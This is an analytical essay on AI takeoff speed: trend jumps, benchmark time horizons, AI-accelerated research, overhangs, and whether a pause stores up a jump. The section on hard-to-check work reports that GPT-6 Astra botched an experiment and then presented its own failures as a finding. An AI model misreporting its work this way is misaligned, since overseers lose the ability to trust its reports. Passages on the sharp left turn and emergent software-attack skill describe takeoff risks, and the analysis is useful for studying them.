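But some of these advances were much less useful at first than their measurements suggest. The 1858 cable failed within weeks. The steamship *Great Eastern* was far larger than any earlier ship but lost money as a passenger liner. Christiano told Yudkowsky in 2021 that innovations usually have small effects at first and come to resemble ordinary industries as they scale up. Both cases fit this pattern. Nuclear weapons fit it least well, and Shulman, who had used the AI Impacts data, considered them an extreme case.

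### Was AlphaGo ahead of its trend?

In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and Yudkowsky counts this as a sudden advance. Christiano tried to measure the size of the advance during their 2021 conversations, and his estimate grew as he worked.

Christiano first measured progress in stones, the head start that a weaker Go player receives. Go programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. The first version of AlphaGo that DeepMind described was four or five stones stronger than the programs of 2012, roughly in line with that trend. A self-taught successor from 2017 was about eight stones stronger than that version. After allowing about three stones for extra computing power, Christiano estimated that the successor was perhaps six years ahead of the trend.

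Christiano then repeated the calculation in Elo, a rating system in which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. Programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and the 2017 program was about 3,200 points above the best of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, so the program was 11 years ahead of the trend. Faster hardware explained part of the gap, and games between versions of one program tend to exaggerate differences, but his final guess was still that the program was about 10 years ahead.

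Yudkowsky worried that, with hindsight, somebody could always find a measure that makes a surprise look predictable. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014. Shulman had studied the same trend in advance and bet on AlphaGo to beat Lee.

AI Impacts considers jumps of about ten years rare, so Go is an exception to smooth progress on a stated target. Christiano attributes the jump to DeepMind spending far more than any of the few people who had worked on Go programs before. Researchers had always selected for stronger play, but only weakly until DeepMind invested. A similar jump is less likely in a skill on which the industry already spends billions than in one that only a handful of academics have studied.

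### Abilities that seem to come from nowhere

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One example is arithmetic. Versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit sums right until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable settings of a network), and then accuracy rose sharply.

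*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that abilities seem to emerge suddenly in larger models because of how the tests are scored. On one large collection of tests, over 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. If an answer has ten symbols and all of them must be right, a model that gets each symbol right 80% of the time succeeds on 11% of answers. At 90% per symbol it succeeds on 35%, and at 99% it succeeds on 90%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, the same models improved smoothly with size.

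Some sudden improvements remain even when models receive partial credit. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models do no better than guessing until their pretraining loss falls below a certain value, even under continuous scoring rules. All-or-nothing scoring may also fit the user's needs, since an accountant has little use for a ten-digit total with one wrong digit.

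Both findings fit the general part of Christiano's argument. Developers pretrain models to reduce the loss, which falls smoothly as models grow, and skill at arithmetic is nearly a by-product.

### Longer and longer tasks

The best-known measure for current systems comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's *time horizon* as how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts.

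METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. For a minority of tasks, it uses estimates instead. Each AI attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the AI's chance of success at each task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

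The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR (2026) estimates that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, based on its original set of tasks. Growth has since sped up. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated separate doubling times for 2024 and for 2025 up to August. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give the newest figure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

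| Period | Time to double | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Latest figure, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks. It assumes that each model has a single level of ability, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability matches a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%. Epoch fits these values to all the scores together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

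In late 2025 Epoch found that the best score on this index had risen by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch set the scale so that GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch had tested Astra by late October 2026, so the 16-point rise took at most about 15 months, which is close to the pace since April 2024.

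### A jump or a steeper slope?

Progress on both measures therefore sped up after 2024, at about the time developers began to reward correct reasoning. AI Impacts counts a steeper slope as a jump only if it puts progress far ahead of the old trend.

Progress has sped up, but so far it has not moved far ahead of the old trend. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is about 4.75 doublings, which took 20 months instead of the 33 they would have taken at the old rate. Even if we ignore the change of tasks, AI is only about 13 months ahead of the old trend, after a period that included many new models. For comparison, Christiano put the Go program of 2017 about 10 years ahead of its trend.

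Some people expected a sharper jump. ryan_greenblatt, for example, thought that a huge increase in reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025. Progress that year was somewhat faster than before, but there were no very large jumps.

Single steps can look more dramatic. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. At the old rate, that increase would have taken nearly nine months. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true increase could have been almost nothing or more than two years of progress at the old rate. METR's set had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once.

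In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was far too low and guessed over 100 hours, if anybody could still measure it. She also doubts that the measure will stay meaningful, because people can usually divide a month-long project into shorter pieces.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Mythos, a more powerful Anthropic model, and warned that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* recounts the alarm that followed, including the forecaster Peter Wildeford's worry that Mythos had "broken" the graph. We can't use a test that is running out of hard tasks to determine whether a model is slightly or enormously better than the last one.

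The shorter tasks have problems too. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had just 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range where all the frontier progress of 2025 took place. The later set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. In METR (2026), one of the measure's main creators warns that many people overstate how precise the horizons are.

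These errors affect the horizons much more than the growth rate. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, the doubling time stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, treating the human times as uncertain. He found that plausible errors could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. He couldn't rule out that METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would distort the growth rate.

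Task length may also be an uneven scale of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An AI improving at a constant rate would seem to jump ahead between 2 and 30 minutes. This can't explain the acceleration since March 2025, because the best models were already past that range.

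A single benchmark can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose its questions are all about equally hard, and a model needs to gain eight points on Epoch's index to raise its benchmark score from 12% to 88%. At 15 points a year, this takes about six months, even though general ability rises steadily. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, and quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who considers the result a step change. On Epoch's index, Astra is only four points above OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

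### AI that speeds up AI research

Progress may be speeding up partly because of AI itself. METR examined how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on the company's own capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's broader estimate of about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report METR's guess that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI.

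Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. But if METR is right, AI progress could become extremely fast without a sudden jump, which is the kind of takeoff Christiano expects.

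Anthropic's scores also show that how smooth progress looks depends heavily on when companies finish and release models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the published points and suspected a substantial jump with the first Mythos model, followed by moderately faster progress. A jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted the points quite well. METR's analysis counts against a jump with no acceleration, but with so few models it is hard to distinguish a jump plus a modest acceleration from a larger acceleration. If a company keeps a strong model private for six months, public scores will also show a jump that did not happen inside the company.

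### Work that is hard to check

Time horizons and most benchmarks rely on answers that a computer can grade. Epoch AI has also given models the work of its own staff, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for a human employee. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on tasks that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

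Epoch tested newer models a few weeks later. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as its predecessor, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Fable 5.1 had also scored 65% in October. If Epoch graded both rounds the same way, Fable improved a great deal at this work between versions while GPT hardly improved, yet Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch's index.

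METR found a similar gap. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but they started from a lower level. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended tasks.

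Companies' own records suggest a large gap between AI's benchmark results and its performance in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark trends with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the length implied by benchmarks was 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trends predicted.

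This complicates the comparison with Christiano's prediction, because he expects steady growth in *usefulness*. Developers reward checkable answers in training partly because they are easy to reward, and progress has been smoothest and fastest on those answers. Usefulness also depends on the rest of the work. Epoch treats a score of 65% as a failed task, since somebody still has to find and fix the mistakes. It began automating its simplest charts only once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one in a single try.

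The value of AI on any one task can therefore rise suddenly when the quality of its work becomes acceptable. Across thousands of tasks, these jumps should average out into a fairly smooth rise, unless many of the tasks depend on the same ability that AI lacks. For example, if they all need better judgment, they might become automatable together.

### Skills that nobody trained for

Christiano's argument is consistent with sudden jumps in skills that developers weren't aiming at, and at least one important skill seems to have jumped this way. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, describes a model that was unusually good at attacking software. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model to do this and attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

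In one test, Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

All-or-nothing scoring could account for much of this jump. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and every step must succeed. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes 0.6% of attacks, and one that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 35%. The success rate per step has risen by half, but the share of attacks that succeed has risen nearly sixtyfold. That is a real increase in danger for anyone defending a browser, even if the underlying skill improved smoothly. Developers were aiming at coding all along and improving it fast, and security skill was a closely related by-product.

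Reasoning without writing anything down may be another case. Developers mostly train models to work through hard problems in writing, so the ability to solve them without writing is closer to a by-product. Researchers using data up to April 2026 predicted that time horizons for this kind of reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning) puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes already. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test, but even the lower end is more than a year ahead of the forecast.

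These two cases fit the argument, but they don't show that untargeted skills jump more often than targeted ones. People notice an untargeted skill because it rose sharply, and nobody keeps a list of the ones that improved slowly.

### Shulman's test

In September 2021 Yudkowsky kept asking what his opponents would accept as an early sign that he was right. Shulman offered "huge kinks in loss graphs on automated programming/Putnam problems". (The Putnam is a hard mathematics competition for North American undergraduates.) The kinks would have to come from a local discovery with a much bigger impact than the transformer, rather than from scaling up inputs. Yudkowsky agreed that this was much more likely on his view, though he didn't predict it specifically for the next three years.

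Scores on Putnam problems have since risen abruptly. PutnamBench restates several hundred of them in a form that lets a computer check the proofs. In April 2025, DeepSeek's DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 49 of 658 problems, or 7%. That September, a system called Hilbert, which Apple researchers helped develop, proved 462 of 660, or 70%.

It is much less clear that one discovery caused this. Hilbert combined a specialized prover with a large general-purpose reasoning model and let them make many attempts, so its inputs differed greatly from those of the system it is being compared with. Small changes in loss can also produce large changes in scores. If a typical proof takes 20 steps, going from 7% to 70% requires raising the success rate per step from about 88% to 98%.

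Reasoning training is the best candidate for Shulman's discovery. It made R1-Zero far better at competition mathematics using a small fraction of the processor time spent on pretraining, so extra computing power can't explain the gain. To compare it with the transformer, we would need to know how much more pretraining the same improvement would have taken. On METR's measure of programming and related work, reasoning training made the trend steeper. Yudkowsky can fairly cite the mathematics scores as a sudden advance on something developers wanted, but the evidence doesn't meet Shulman's full condition.

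Shulman had good reason to exclude progress that comes from spending more. Suppose an AI's ability rises by 5 points whenever its developer uses ten times as much computing power. If computing power grows fourfold a year, ability rises by 3 points a year. If the developer starts increasing it sixteenfold a year, ability rises by 6 points a year, and a graph of ability over time shows an acceleration without any new discoveries. Christiano made a similar point about the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which involved spending about a hundred times as much. Growing budgets can also hide a slowdown in new ideas. Plotting ability against computing power would separate the effect of spending from the effect of new ideas, but for the leading models only the companies have the figures.

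## Could unused resources still build up and be released at once?

Even developers who always aim at useful abilities may go years without a method that makes good use of their computers. If the supply of computing power keeps growing in the meantime, whoever finds the method will have far more to run it on. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* counts this unused computing power as an overhang to the extent that leading companies could quickly improve their systems, especially by training with more of it, if they wanted to and the rules allowed it.

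Other resources can build up too. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* includes separate stocks for investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, as well as the gap between the computing power needed to train a system and to run it. A commenter on the AI Impacts post guesses that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 processors but could run it on about 8. On those figures, the machines that trained it could have run about 1,250 copies as soon as training ended. Developers might therefore be able to run many copies of the first AI that can do good research as soon as they finish training it.

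The present AI boom began with an overhang of unused resources, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, factories were making close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mostly for video games. Vast amounts of text existed in digital form, and most office work had moved onto computers. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since the start of 2022.

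But that growth took more than four years, and METR's time horizons stayed on their earlier trend throughout its early part. People had to redesign chips and build data centres before they could use most of what was available. A large overhang therefore doesn't guarantee a jump, because it also matters how fast people can use it.

### Learning that died with the learner

Human evolution may have involved a much larger overhang. If our ancestors' brains could support cumulative culture long before culture took off, the missing ingredient was a good enough way to pass knowledge on. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, works out how much learning might have been going to waste. (The "sharp left turn" is a sudden gain in an AI's general ability that also breaks the methods people had used to keep it safe.)

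Pope argues that in most species, individuals learn throughout their lives, but what they learned is lost when they die. They pass on only their genes, and natural selection changes the mix of genes slightly each generation. Humans also pass on some of what they learn.

Pope assumes that a brain updates twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. One brain then makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step of natural selection. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn becomes a lasting part of culture, that leaves about 120,000 updates per generation. Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

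These units are very imprecise. One round of selection acts on many genes across a whole population, while many of a brain's updates must be about things like where somebody left a spear. Even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, culture would still be a hundred times faster than genes.

Pope's account fits well with Christiano's, since it estimates how much became available when natural selection's neglect of culture ended.

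Pope thinks AI has no comparable stock of unused resources. To recreate the human situation, developers would have to let a system learn for billions of steps, delete it, change its design very slightly and start again. Developers have found that training one big model works much better than dividing the same computing power among millions of tiny ones.

Developers train each new model from scratch, so some learning is lost. But training each leading model takes far more computing power than training the one before. If the increase is tenfold each time, all the earlier models together took about 11% as much as the newest, so even reusing their training perfectly would gain little.

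Pope also doubted that OpenAI had used as much computing power to tune GPT-4's design and training as it used for the final run. That may be wrong for the industry today, since Epoch AI found that companies spend most of their R&D computing budget outside the final run. But even if final runs got only a tenth of the total, moving everything into them would increase their computing power only tenfold, far short of a billionfold.

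Pope thinks a fast takeoff could still happen if AIs start contributing more to AI research than people do, or if they gather their own training data, for example by running biological experiments in quick succession. He expects either to produce a smaller relative jump than culture did for our ancestors, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it.

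### Did other animals really lose what they learned?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied that Pope's history of our ancestors is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals have many ways to pass things on without genes. Young animals imitate their parents, hormones in the womb affect offspring, and beavers inherit dams. Since such routes have evolved many times, Kulveit finds it suspicious that a huge gain from exactly this kind of inheritance should have remained untapped.

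He also points to mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey does something and when it sees another do the same. They make up about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex, which suggests to him that monkeys have plenty of capacity for copying. But cebus monkeys apparently can't learn a technique by watching it, so this evidence is weaker than it seems.

Kulveit's objection looks stronger when we apply Pope's arithmetic to animals. If animals passed on even one millionth of what they learned, their culture would advance 1,200 times faster than their genes. Many animals have traditions, but the arithmetic doesn't explain why their cultures haven't advanced that quickly.

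Pope answered that the other routes already carry about as much as they can. They give each generation about the same head start, so they don't speed up progress. Suppose genes add 1 unit of ability per generation, and traditions are worth a fixed 50 units that each generation must relearn. After 100 generations the animals have 150 units and still gain only 1 per generation. If culture instead adds 10 new units every generation, they have 1,100 after the same 100 generations.

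Kulveit doubts that the routes for passing on knowledge were full. He thinks it's more likely that passing on extra knowledge wasn't worth the effort, which is close to Boyd and Richerson's start-up problem. He compares language to a modem, which lets an ordinary telephone line carry far more data without changing the wire. He suggests that the decisive event may have been when cultural practices began to spread faster than they died out. That would have started a second evolutionary search, running in many brains at once, which led to such things as fire and specialized trades.

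According to *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, Kulveit's point is that nobody agrees which innovation made the difference for humans. This matters for AI because an innovation can arrive more suddenly than a gradual increase in capacity. Developers who already use their computers efficiently could still be surprised if they lack such an innovation.

Kulveit also thinks there is obvious waste in how AI learns. Someone could explain a new idea to GPT-4, but none of it would carry over to a new chat. In much the same way, what an animal learns is lost when it dies.

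Pope advises that we stop citing evolution altogether once we understand why humans leapt ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out almost every argument from comparable cases. Pope replied in the comments that, given how evolution works, the human leap was almost certain whether or not learning systems in general tend to jump, so it is no evidence that they do.

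This is Christiano's Bayesian limit with *p* and *q* both close to 1. Kulveit's objections are reasons to choose lower values, and so to treat the human case as some evidence.

Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope leaves out much of what makes culture powerful. Besides passing ideas on, people discard the bad ones and keep building on the rest. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics without having seen any new data. AI models at the time could often identify whether an idea made sense, but they couldn't permanently update their stored knowledge as a result.

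If AI gains this ability, the overhang might consist of already published work. Byrnes says the data needed to answer a question in neuroscience often already exist in papers that nobody has analysed well. An AI with good judgment and lasting memory could work through those papers without waiting for new experiments. Even so, Byrnes expects the change to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

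Pope is less optimistic about learning of this kind. A system can improve by producing many answers and training on the best, but only while it can tell which are best. In chess the rules determine who won, but in most fields, he says, an AI's scores for its own work eventually diverge from the work's real quality. Good judgment in such fields may therefore be what is most likely to release unused knowledge.

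### Late ideas and growing computing power

Much depends on whether computing power is a *substitute* for insight or a *complement* to it. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo explains that if it is a substitute, an insight matters less when developers have more computing power, so steady growth in computing power smooths out the uneven arrival of insights. If it is a complement, an insight matters more when there is more computing power to use it on, so a late discovery causes a bigger jump.

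Suppose usable computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. An insight that arrives four years late can then be applied to about 39 times as much computing power (2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 ≈ 39). The table shows how three hypothetical insights would change the amount of useful computation, starting from 1 unit.

| Effect of the insight | If somebody finds it on time | If somebody finds it four years late |
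|---|---|---|
| Saves a fixed 1 unit of computation | 1 becomes 2 | 39 becomes 40 |
| Makes every unit ten times as productive | 1 becomes 10 | 39 becomes 390 |
| Removes a limit of 1 unit on what developers can use | 1 stays 1, then grows 2.5-fold a year | 1 becomes 39 |

An insight that saves a fixed amount of computation doubles the total at the start but adds less than 3% four years later, so by then growth in computing power has nearly replaced it. An insight that makes computation ten times as productive gives a tenfold gain at either date. It adds 39 times as much computation if it comes four years later, but AI performance often depends on ratios, and where it does, the jump would look much the same. An insight that removes a limit is the dangerous case, because four years of growth take effect at once.

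In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that a tenfold gain in efficiency could set off a sudden takeoff, but he thought it more likely to begin when an insight takes some step from impossible to possible "with a lot of computing power". In the story he was drafting, Google publishes a method that seems to be only a 20% improvement. Another project then adapts it so that an AI can keep learning as it works, which no earlier version of that AI could do.

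Ngo's best guess, though a very uncertain one, is that computing power and insight used to be substitutes and are now complements. Researchers once built a lot of knowledge about particular tasks into their programs, which reduced the computation needed. More recently they have favoured general methods that work better as computers improve. In at least some experiments since Ngo made this guess, models with more pretraining have gained more from reinforcement learning, as would be expected if the two are complements.

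In the dangerous case, developers can't yet use more computing power, so they have little reason to buy it. An unused stock therefore grows only if something else supports it. Demand for video games funded the graphics processors, and better foraging presumably fed our ancestors' growing brains. Today, revenue from ordinary AI products could fund computers that a later discovery makes much more useful.

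### Crowded fields and neglected corners

How late an insight arrives depends partly on how many people are looking for it. Suppose each team has a 1% chance per year of finding it. Ten teams would take about ten years on average, while a thousand would take about five weeks. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, it increases more than 9,000-fold in ten years and about 10% in five weeks.

This is roughly why Christiano expects small overhangs. He claims that a field where many people are making steady progress rarely sees giant jumps, and that a field worth a lot of money usually attracts many people. By the time AI is close to transforming the world, he expects the relevant research to be far more crowded than work on language models was in 2021.

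The calculation assumes the teams search independently. If a thousand teams all follow the same ten lines of research, they may do little better than ten teams. Yudkowsky thinks people can fail to notice a good idea for an arbitrarily long time, and asked whether Christiano's view requires the decisive research to be in the mainstream rather than in some "weird corner". Christiano agreed that it requires something like that.

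They tested this on EfficientZero, a program from 2021 that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play. Yudkowsky first thought it might refute Christiano's view as applied to current AI. But by one estimate it was only about four times as efficient as the earlier program MuZero, and Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold. Yudkowsky accepted that a fourfold gain over two years was normal and conceded the point to Christiano.

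The details of the case give each of them some support. DeepMind had been doing very similar work, so more than one team was active even in this area. However, a DeepMind employee told Beth Barnes, who joined the discussion, that the company had tried the central technique before it was focused on learning from little data, and that it hadn't helped then. Barnes had the impression that DeepMind ignored it for a while afterwards. So a known technique can go unused because it doesn't help with what people are currently measuring.

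Christiano said it would seriously challenge his view if big applications of AI came from clever insights in uncrowded fields. He thought an outsider could beat the large laboratories, but he would bet against it every time. Yudkowsky still thought a small team could beat companies with vastly larger budgets, but he no longer considered this the most likely path, because so many recent results had needed enormous amounts of computing power.

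The mainstream has become much more crowded since then. Second Thoughts reports that hundreds of AI start-ups have each raised $100 million or more. But only five companies have been able to spend the billions needed to develop a leading model, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, lead with broadly similar products. So a lot of money may be going into a fairly narrow range of ideas.

If a start-up did find a better approach, Second Thoughts considers the leading companies at least as likely to adopt it as the start-up is to overtake them. Their adopting it would limit the start-up's advantage but could make the jump in AI bigger, because a neglected idea would quickly reach the companies with the most computers.

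### When aiming at usefulness prevents an overhang

Direct optimization for useful ability should keep overhangs small under these conditions:

- A weak version of the missing ingredient already helps, so developers profit from it early and have a reason to improve it.
- Many teams are searching, and they try different things.
- Developers notice when extra spending brings poor returns and can move the money elsewhere.
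- Using the accumulated stock requires years of construction or experiments, so even a sudden discovery has gradual effects.

It is much less likely to prevent an overhang under these:

- The ingredient does nothing useful until it is nearly complete, as with copying in Boyd and Richerson's model.
- Other products pay for the stock, so it keeps growing while nobody can use it fully.
- Researchers judge new ideas by the same few tests, and the missing idea doesn't help on those.
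- Developers want an ability but can't measure it well enough to reward it.
- The rules forbid developers to use resources that they already have.

### Would a pause store up a jump?

A deliberate pause in training would be one such rule. Developers would know how to use more computing power but would have to wait. Some people therefore argue that a pause is dangerous, because chips would keep improving during it and companies would train far larger systems as soon as it ended.

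How large this effect could be depends on how long the pause lasts. Second Thoughts says that global AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. The table compares this with growth of 2.5-fold a year.

| Length of the pause | Growth in computing power at 2.5-fold a year | Growth if it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
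| 1 year | 2.5 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 6.3 times | 11 times |
| 4 years | 39 times | 116 times |

Very little unused computing power builds up during a wait of a few months, but a lot could build up during a pause of several years. This assumes that companies keep building computers at the usual rate during the pause and can use them all for training afterwards.

A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* gives a more alarming example, in which a billion dollars buys 64 times as much computing power after a three-year pause. This assumes three new generations of graphics processors, each four times as good as the last. But the RTX 3090 came out in 2020 and its successor in 2022. At one generation every two years, a three-year pause would multiply the computing power a billion dollars buys by about eight.

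AI Impacts argues that a pause leads to rapid progress later only if two conditions hold. First, the restriction must end suddenly, or companies must find a way around it. Second, companies must be able to catch up with where they would have been, instead of resuming at the old rate from where they stopped. AI Impacts expects them to catch up partially.

Developers are unlikely to catch up fully after a pause because they learn from each training run. A very large run would go better if the company had completed one a tenth of the size a year before. Better models also bring in revenue, investment, talented staff and data, so companies would get less of these during a pause. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* adds that fewer people would enter the field and investors would spend less on supporting infrastructure. A sharp jump would be easier to understand if a pause held back only one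 input while everything else kept growing.

If companies cancelled data centres or chip factory upgrades during a pause, long construction times would also keep them from catching up quickly afterwards. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says that data centres using more than a gigawatt of power typically take several years to build. Meta's Hyperion site has a lead time of four to five years, and a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years.

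But they might not cancel them. A pause on training new models would still let companies sell access to existing ones, and Second Thoughts reports that demand for this already exceeds supply. Rental prices have begun to rise sharply even for four-year-old chips. Companies would probably keep building computers to serve customers, and when the pause ended they could switch some of them to training, allowing a sudden increase in the size of training runs.

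Other technologies offer little guidance. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* finds no other technology that caught up rapidly after a pause. In a later discussion of the post, someone examined navies between the world wars, and the tonnage figures seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. A reply on the AI Impacts blog points out that AI may be different, because research on most technologies would stop during a pause, while the computing power that AI needs would keep getting cheaper.

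AI that can do AI research would make the stock of computers more dangerous. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* finds that pausing work on software efficiency can greatly increase the maximum speed of a takeoff if powerful AI is near. Companies would have more computing power when AI first became able to do the research, so they could start with more AI researchers. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, a two-year delay would let them start with about six times as many. The model is only illustrative, but it shows that the effect of a pause depends on which work is paused as well as on how long the pause lasts.

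A full catch-up would squeeze several years of progress into a shorter period, but it wouldn't put AI ahead of where it would have been without the pause. AI Impacts thinks this would be bad for safety, because time is most valuable when researchers have powerful models to study. An early pause followed by a rush could give them more time with weak systems and less with strong ones.

Others worry more about the delay itself. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting if we consider only the interests of people alive now. By this standard, a pause that led to a rush afterwards would look even worse than one that only delayed the benefits.

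Governments could avoid the rush by relaxing the limit gradually, which AI Impacts suggests as one option. Suppose they cap the size of training runs for two years while computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, and then let the cap rise fivefold a year. The largest runs would take about another 2.6 years to reach the size they would have been without the cap. Progress would be faster than usual during that time, but nobody could use all the built-up computing power at once.
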